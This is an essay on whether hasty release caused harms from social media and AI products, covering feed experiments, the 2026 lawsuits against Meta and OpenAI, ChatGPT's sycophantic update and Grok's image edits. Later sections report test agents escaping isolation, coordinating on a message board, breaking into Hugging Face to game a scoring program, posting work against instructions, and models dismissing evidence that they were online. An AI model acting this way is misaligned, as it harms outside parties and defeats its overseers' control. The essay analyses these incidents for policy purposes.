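Political division is a milder harm than violence, and researchers can study it by experiment. The largest attempt was a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. In three of its experiments, each with more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users, researchers changed the feeds of a randomly chosen group from late September to late December.

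Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced Facebook's ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first, and did the same for about 21,000 Instagram users. People spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less abusive language on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts. People saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and learned less about current events. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed people about a third fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that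 shared their politics.

None of these changes significantly affected polarisation, measured either by how far apart people's views on policy were or by *affective polarisation*, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 SD on each of the attitudes they had chosen in advance. That makes it unlikely that like-minded feeds were transforming American politics within a few months. But 0.12 SD is larger than any of the average mental health effects found when people gained or lost Facebook, so the experiment could have missed a political effect as large as those.

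A sharper objection to the study of chronological feeds concerned its timing. Around the election, Meta put dozens of emergency measures in place to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, calculated that these measures cut misinformation in the ordinary ranked feed by at least 24 per cent. The study therefore compared chronological feeds with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual. Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had already warned that results might differ under other conditions or with a different algorithm. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means the result may not describe Facebook in a normal month.

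The objection is strongest against the finding that ranking reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources. It is weaker against the null results on polarisation, because removing reshares also greatly changed the news people saw but affected their attitudes no more than removing ranking did. A bigger problem is that the participants had already used Facebook for years, and their friends' feeds did not change during the study. If a decade of ranked feeds had changed participants' politics, or their friends', three months without one might not reverse that.

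### What newer experiments changed

Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, suggest that both the content of a feed and the order of events matter. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension, so they did not need the company's permission. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 users installed the extension, which used an AI model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy and move them up or down the feed. After ten days, seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. Americans' feelings typically shift by about that much in three years.

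This need not contradict the Facebook results. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds other political ones, and the two effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile material. They asked people about their feelings only during the experiment or shortly afterwards, so nobody knows whether the change lasts.

The second experiment tested whether turning off a ranked feed reverses its effects. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks, publishing the results in 2026 as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative on several issues, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who switched from the ranked to the chronological feed did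 not become less conservative. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. The Facebook experiments, which only turned ranking off, may therefore have missed effects that ranking had when people first encountered it. Neither switch on X changed affective polarisation.

### Why the effects differ from place to place

Deactivation studies have mixed results too. Americans who quit Facebook before the 2018 election became less polarised in their views on policy, but those who quit in 2020 did not. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues had users quit for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide (*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, 2021). They expected this to improve attitudes between ethnic groups, but those who quit thought worse of other groups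 than those who stayed. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed the users' home areas were, perhaps because people with few neighbours from other groups meet them mainly online.

The best evidence that local conditions matter comes from Russia, because the cities compared had the same government and used the same platform. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn et al., 2019) found that the spread of VK, the Russian counterpart of Facebook, led to more ethnic hate crime only in cities where nationalism was already strong. The effects in Germany were likewise concentrated where far-right users were. What followed the German law suggests that moderation matters too.

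Myanmar in 2017 had intense prejudice, an army that was spreading it, few other sources of news and almost no moderators. The American experiments took place in a country with many news outlets, while Meta's emergency measures were in force. Their null results are reassuring about a few months of ordinary politics in the United States, but they provide very little evidence about the same product's effects in places where hardly anyone at the company can read the posts.

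## Was speed to blame, and why did correction take so long?

Haste is a plausible cause of what went wrong in Myanmar, which Facebook entered with almost nobody who could read Burmese. It explains less of what happened elsewhere. In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed, learned within the year that the change rewarded anger, and then left most of it in place. Facebook earned its money from advertising, which rewards attention, and American law protected it from most lawsuits over what its users posted. Either fact explains that episode at least as well as haste does. If haste did the damage, companies should test for longer before release, but longer tests won't help much if a company already knows about a harm and profits from leaving it alone.

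### What Facebook's staff knew

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. One of them, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), traced the history of the 2018 change. That January, Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to each other, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. According to internal memos, the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

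Facebook measured success with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30, whether it was friendly or hostile. So a holiday photograph with 100 likes would score 100, while a post that provoked ten people into long, furious comments would score 300, before adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But many users surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were spreading best and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had an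 interest in complaining because BuzzFeed had lost traffic, but Facebook's data scientists came to the same conclusion. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent, and that the team attributed this to the new formula.

The same month, a data scientist proposed limiting posts that reach people through long chains of reshares. A year later Facebook reduced the boost it gave to such posts, but only on civic and health topics and in a few countries, including Myanmar. Early tests suggested this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then asked to extend the fix. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the measure of meaningful social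 interactions). In August 2021, three and a half years after the original change, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on comments and shares for political posts.

These documents are better evidence of what Facebook knew than of how much harm the formula did. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, and in the later experiment, removing reshares from people's feeds had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Managers may also have stopped listening for reasons other than money. The activist Eli Pariser, quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), described a period of sincere soul-searching after the 2016 election. He thought it began to fade in March 2018, when Facebook came under attack from all sides after disclosing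 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of people.

### Haste, advertising or weak liability

If the main problem was releasing products before testing them, Facebook should have been unaware of a harm at release and repaired it after finding out. Myanmar fits the first part of that description. The 2018 change fits neither part very well, because the company ran tests and surveys and then rejected the wider repair. More testing before release might not have caught the problem. A trial on 1 per cent of users can show how readers respond to a new formula, but a political party won't rewrite its posts for so few readers. The parties and publishers adapted only once the formula applied to everyone.

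The advertising explanation predicts that a company will fix a known harm when the fix is easy and refuse when it would reduce users' attention. Stepanov's memo is close to direct evidence of that. Advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020. *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) reports that a judge later found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications to keep users, especially teenagers, on its platforms for longer. Facebook doesn't simply maximise the minutes people spend on it, though, since its 2018 change reduced them. A network funded by subscriptions would also want its users to keep coming back. The best test would compare similar networks with different sources of income, which is difficult because almost every large one sells advertising.

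Weak liability in the United States comes mainly from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields websites from legal responsibility for what other people post on them. If weak liability is what mattered, platforms should behave better when the law does hold them responsible, and there is some evidence that they do. Tweets about refugees became slightly less toxic after Germany introduced its law on removing hate speech, and in 2026 Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use of its apps a few months after losing its first jury trials. Section 230 can't be the whole explanation, because it is an American law and much of the harm happened elsewhere.

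The three explanations are compatible. Haste explains Facebook's ignorance in Myanmar, advertising explains its reluctance to fix a fault it knew about, and weak liability explains why that reluctance had so few consequences for the company. Haste is the weakest of the three explanations for the years after 2018.

### Twenty-two years from launch to verdict

Speed may have done more damage by letting Facebook grow so large before anyone understood it. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the general problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Nobody can predict a technology's effects well until many people use it, but by then people have built their habits and businesses around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

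In 2005 a regulator could have changed Facebook with little disruption, but would not have known which changes to ask for. By 2021 Facebook had nearly three billion users, and a change to its feed could ruin other companies. Topix, which hosted local news forums, lost 53 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz found more than a dozen publishing executives who had stopped relying on Facebook.

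| Date | Event | Years since launch |
|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Facebook opens at Harvard | 0 |
| March 2015 | A researcher warns its staff about anti-Muslim violence in Myanmar | 11.1 |
| June 2017 | Germany passes its law on removing hate speech | 13.4 |
| January 2018 | Zuckerberg cites research that passive use is bad for well-being | 13.9 |
| 2020 | Allcott and colleagues publish a large randomised experiment on quitting Facebook | about 16 |
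| August 2023 | The EU's Digital Services Act starts to bind the largest platforms | 19.6 |
| December 2025 | Australia's age limit takes effect | 21.8 |
| March 2026 | Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles find against Meta | 22.1 |

The Digital Services Act is the broadest of these laws. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to children and mental health, and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

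Counting 22 years somewhat overstates the delay, because the Los Angeles case concerned Instagram, which launched in 2010, and YouTube. On mental health, about 14 years passed before Zuckerberg publicly cited the research, two more before the experiment, and another six before the verdicts. Most of the delay therefore came before there was good evidence, and that is the half of Collingridge's dilemma that sounds unavoidable.

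Some of that ignorance was avoidable, however. Braghieri and colleagues published their college study in 2022, but the survey behind it was complete by 2008, and Facebook presumably knew when it had reached each college, dates the researchers had to reconstruct. Lawmakers also don't always wait for proof. Germany passed its law in the same year that Müller and Schwarz first linked Facebook to attacks on refugees, and Australia acted while researchers were still arguing about social media's effects on teenagers.

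### The trials of 2026

The plaintiffs in Los Angeles avoided Section 230 by suing over the design of the apps, such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of what the plaintiff had seen. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta 70 per cent responsible (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). Two of the 12 jurors consistently disagreed.

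Meta blamed KGM's turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about how social media affects the average teenager, which is what the researchers disagree about.

ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and that Meta appealed in July. YouTube appealed about a week later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Thousands of similar suits are pending. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that a second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers with depression and eating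 disorders, ended without a verdict when Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November. Settlements compensate people sooner but leave open whether the apps caused the harm.

States have won much larger sums. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. In August a judge added $567 million, most of it to treat young people, after finding that the company had created a public nuisance. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, compared the public nuisance theory to the one used against lead paint manufacturers and polluting factories. Used this way, it is an attempt to charge Meta for an externality. The $942 million total is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) put at about $60 billion. Meta said it would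 appeal.

On 26 August Meta settled with nearly every other state, without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), or up to $18 billion, according to Meta. The deal, which needed a court's approval, gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift. The limit drops to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta (2026) said that it "cannot do it alone" and called on TikTok and YouTube to follow. This claim serves Meta's interests, but it is also plausible, since teenagers locked out of Instagram can open TikTok.

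The largest penalty came in a privacy case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about who controlled their data. Meta had argued for at most $3.4 billion and expects to win on appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The penalty equals about five months of Meta's profit, yet its shares rose 2 per cent after the announcement, perhaps because investors doubt it will pay the full amount.

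Judges have also found that one protection can obstruct another. The New Mexico court said it could not make Meta demand proof of age from children under 13, because a federal law on children's privacy stops the company from collecting their data. It instead ordered Meta to try to build a model that predicts which users are under 13.

### Which safeguards failed?

Trial and error is safe when faults are minor, visible, reversible and borne by the maker. The harm from social media was minor for most users, whose mental health suffered only slightly on average, but clearly not for everyone. It was also very hard to see, because Facebook kept working and the damage appeared only in surveys that outsiders had to run. The harm was only partly reversible, since Facebook could have changed its formula back in an afternoon, but that would not have restored the old habits of parties and publishers,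 and nothing could undo an attack on a refugee.

The condition that the maker bears the harm was the least met. Users and bystanders were harmed while the company collected the advertising revenue, so it also had little reason to look for the damage.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

AI products resemble social media most closely in scale, but their effects may be harder to measure. Facebook's staggered rollout across colleges gave economists a comparison group. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people in most of the world on a single day in November 2022, so researchers studying its effect on students' moods have no similar set of colleges without it, and good evidence could again arrive late.

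The incentives are partly the same. A chatbot supported by advertising earns more the longer people talk to it. With a flat monthly subscription, each extra conversation uses compute without bringing in more revenue, although a subscriber who depends on the chatbot is less likely to cancel. Some of the companies are also the same. The New Mexico child-safety order requires safeguards for Meta's AI chatbots, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026).

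AI companies may find it harder than social media companies to use Section 230 as a defence, because it covers what other people post and a chatbot writes its own answers. AI companies also test more before release. Frontier labs commonly publish reports on new models, including results of tests for dangerous abilities, while the public learned of Facebook's research on its news feed from a leak. This is an improvement, though a company can still choose what to publish. The head of Instagram admitted in court that he had promoted safety tools for teenagers without disclosing that few had used them in early tests, according to Cutler (2026), in *Meta Platforms to pay up to USD18 billion*.

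The comparison with social media doesn't hold for the most serious harms people fear from AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes its developers' control. Social media did most of its damage gradually, which left time for studies, laws and trials, however slow. A sudden catastrophe would leave no such time, and compensation awarded years later would be of little use. Supporters of steering therefore can't assume from Facebook's carelessness that an AI disaster will follow, nor can supporters of market pace assume that courts will be able to repair the damage afterwards.

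## Has the rapid release of AI products already done harm?

AI products have already hurt people, although the total harm is as hard to measure as it was for social media. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and in early 2026 the chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real women on request. Families and state governments blame ChatGPT for teenagers' suicides, but OpenAI disputes this claim. AI systems have also broken into other companies' computers, mostly while developers were still testing the systems. Hasty release explains some of these cases, but in others the company tested the product and checked for the wrong thing.

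### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI's policy is *iterative deployment*, which means releasing AI systems in steps, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards. The company explains why in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It used to expect human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, a lab would learn little from weaker systems and could at best treat them with exaggerated caution as practice. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If so, the current model is the best guide to the next one, and millions of users will find faults and misuses that no laboratory would have thought of. Gradual release also lets schools and banks adjust in small steps, whereas they would have to adjust all at once if a lab kept its work private for five years and then released everything.

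This is a better argument than "move fast and break things" because it gives the public, not just the company, a reason to want early mistakes. But it only concerns deployment, and it arguably favours slower capability progress, since the lessons from those mistakes carry over best when each step in capability is small.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, said that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, but that a new OpenAI system might differ a lot from the one before (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argued that the slowness of human researchers used to leave gaps between models, when outsiders could study each one and strengthen their defences. He thinks those gaps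 are shrinking as AI takes over more of the research.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected instead to the post's account of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in stages during 2019. The post described OpenAI's handling of the model as a product of the old way of thinking. Brundage, who was there at the time, replied that the staged release was iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He feared the company would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back and would "otherwise, just keep shipping". He has a point, because a policy of learning from each step only works if the company is willing to stop when it learns something bad.

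OpenAI has sometimes paused a release after finding problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work alone for long periods. The model got round restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, so OpenAI withdrew it, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. This small, closely watched release worked as supporters of such releases say it should, but OpenAI couldn't reverse everything. Against instructions, the model had posted its solution to a programming contest on a public website, and other contestants copied the idea before OpenAI took the post down. OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators connected its models to a much more serious incident, a break-in.

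### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

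OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's researchers had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but the company had no test for it in its release process. Managers gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' unease, and released the update.

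The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The fault lasted less than a week, whereas Facebook took three and a half years to expand its tests of a fix for its news feed.

The main cause was a poor test. A longer A/B test would probably have produced the same misleading result, because the users in it liked the responses. Haste played a smaller part. OpenAI could have waited two weeks to look into the testers' unease, with little loss to anyone. The company has since promised to block releases over such doubts even when the metrics look good.

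Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly say that within three days, real use exposed a problem the laboratory had missed. But the A/B test was also a small-scale deployment, and it did not reveal the problem. OpenAI easily withdrew the model, but it could not undo anything a user had already said to her husband or employer on the model's advice.

### Chatbots and teenagers' suicides

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide over months of conversation, and that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week so that it could launch before a rival Google product. OpenAI denies causing his death. It told the court that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

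Other families have brought dozens of suits against OpenAI. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle several similar cases, including one brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy. As with the social media settlements, no court decided whether the product was to blame.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*, 2026). On 14 October eight more states sued in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users to harm themselves or others. All but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans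 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), so demands to restrain AI companies don't come only from the left. OpenAI responded that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The states mostly want changes to ChatGPT, along with penalties and damages. But some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A court that granted those demands would be controlling the progress of AI capabilities through a consumer protection case.

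The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how many deaths chatbots have caused. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With so many people in distress using the product, some would have died whether it helped them, harmed them or made no difference. To find out which effect it had, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without ChatGPT, as the studies of Facebook did. Even if a transcript shows that a chatbot answered a desperate teenager terribly, it can't establish what he would have done otherwise.

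Whatever its cause, a death is the clearest example of a harm that no later update can repair. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI rushed, allowing only a single week for testing. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on, which gives some support to a different explanation. If the tests consisted mainly of short exchanges, more weeks of them would not have helped much. And if the states are right that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people talking, the company had a commercial reason to tolerate the fault, as Facebook did.

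### Grok's pictures

In late December 2025 the social network X gave its users a button for editing any posted picture with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Within days people were using it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and some did the same to pictures of children. Grok often posted the results publicly, under the original photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

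X said it removed illegal material and would punish users who asked for it. On 9 January 2026, it restricted the tool on X to paying subscribers. Less than a week later, it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and British regulators had opened an investigation.

Iterative deployment does not justify this release, because xAI did not need to release the tool to learn of the risk. People had been making fake nude pictures with AI for years, and other companies' image tools generally tried to refuse such requests. An afternoon of testing would have revealed the problem. xAI may have rushed the release without checking, or it may have accepted the risk, since it had long advertised Grok as less restricted than its rivals. It is hard to believe that the company simply did not know, because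 its first remedy was to limit the tool to paying users. Although xAI could switch the feature off quickly, the women in the pictures, many of whom had never used Grok, could not get them back.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as *agents*, meaning they carried out tasks with limited human direction. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but over several days they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

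Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation. It could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

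Many of the agents had been given tasks that seemed to have no solution, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents already had answers that would have passed, and they were trying to defeat a check that the program didn't make.

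OpenAI had warnings weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission, but this information did not reach the people who later handled the problem. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, engineers rebuilt the affected system, and the security tests had restarted by 8 July. OpenAI also had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company calculated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

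Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems. The models had been told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another case occurred in January, but nobody noticed it until August.

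Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, but its September 2026 assessment revised that view. The models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had kept pursuing their tasks when this could do harm. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent, although Anthropic doesn't know how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions when the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test, so mistaken internet access can't explain everything.

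Slower release alone would not have prevented the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic found. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only, and Anthropic's four cases came from tests it runs before release. A rule that delayed public release might make such accidents more likely if labs spent the extra months running more tests without isolating them better. Slower capability progress might have helped if the labs had used the time to secure their tests. OpenAI later paused some of its training to do that work.

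The immediate causes were badly isolated tests, missing monitors and models whose training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Haste may explain why nobody fixed these problems first, and the quick restart in July is the best evidence for it. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but nobody can undo the access that OpenAI's agents gained to five customer datasets. The damage was an externality because Hugging Face and its customers had no say in whether OpenAI ran the tests.

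### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. Fourteen months earlier he had said he was "encouraged" by its response to the Raine case, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

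According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs' incidents support the first part of that reply, but they don't excuse OpenAI if all the labs were careless. The evidence that OpenAI missed warnings is strong because it comes from the company's own report. The claim about its culture is harder to prove, and a count of 80 incidents means little until someone discloses how serious each one was.

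Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each misled user instead, the total could be enormous.

The state sued four months after the attack, while the first big verdicts against Meta came 22 years after Facebook's launch. A break-in has a date and an identifiable victim, so officials didn't have to wait for economists to detect the harm in a survey.

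### Are young workers losing out?

Lost jobs are harder to detect, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread job losses across the workforce, but they did find that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. An occupation is *exposed* if AI can do many of its tasks, as with programming or customer service.

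The Banque de France similarly found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total employment had not noticeably fallen. A firm that needs less junior work can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, so the effect would appear first among people looking for their first job.

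Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). The agency found that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI, such as a weak economy, must explain at least part of the fall. Comparing exposed occupations with others accounts for a slump that affects all young workers equally, but not for one that hits exposed occupations hardest. Technology companies, for instance, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. AI has probably reduced opportunities for some young people in some countries, but nobody can yet say by how much.

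If AI has reduced entry-level hiring, poor testing isn't the cause, because a model that worked perfectly would replace more junior work than a faulty one. The speed that matters here is how fast firms adopt AI. Slower adoption would give students time to choose other careers and firms time to redesign their entry-level jobs, but it would also delay any benefits to everyone else. The harm to individuals can last after hiring recovers. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadians who left college in a recession earned less for about ten years than those who graduated in better times.

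## Why might competing AI companies go faster than any of them wants?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh took this exchange as a sign that each lab would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

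AI labs could keep racing even if they would all prefer to go slower, because each gains from arriving first and bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Economists have built several models of these incentives, and the results depend heavily on how dangerous racing is and how much the labs know about each other.

### Two labs and a prize

Suppose two labs compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same speed, they split it evenly. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Going slowly is safe, but each lab that races cuts the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by a fifth, and a catastrophe leaves both labs with nothing. On average, they can then expect these amounts, in billions of dollars:

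| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| **A races** | A 64, B 16 | A 32, B 32 |

If company B goes slowly, company A expects $64 billion from racing (an 80 per cent chance of $80 billion) and $50 billion from going slowly. If B races, A expects $32 billion from racing and $16 billion from going slowly. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and expect $32 billion each, when they could have expected $50 billion each if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

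When A starts to race against a slow rival, it gains 14 and B loses 34. A has no commercial reason to count B's loss. The table also leaves out the danger to everyone outside the two labs.

### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

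A team that trims its precautions is slightly more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, these effects balance at

safety = μ / (e × n)

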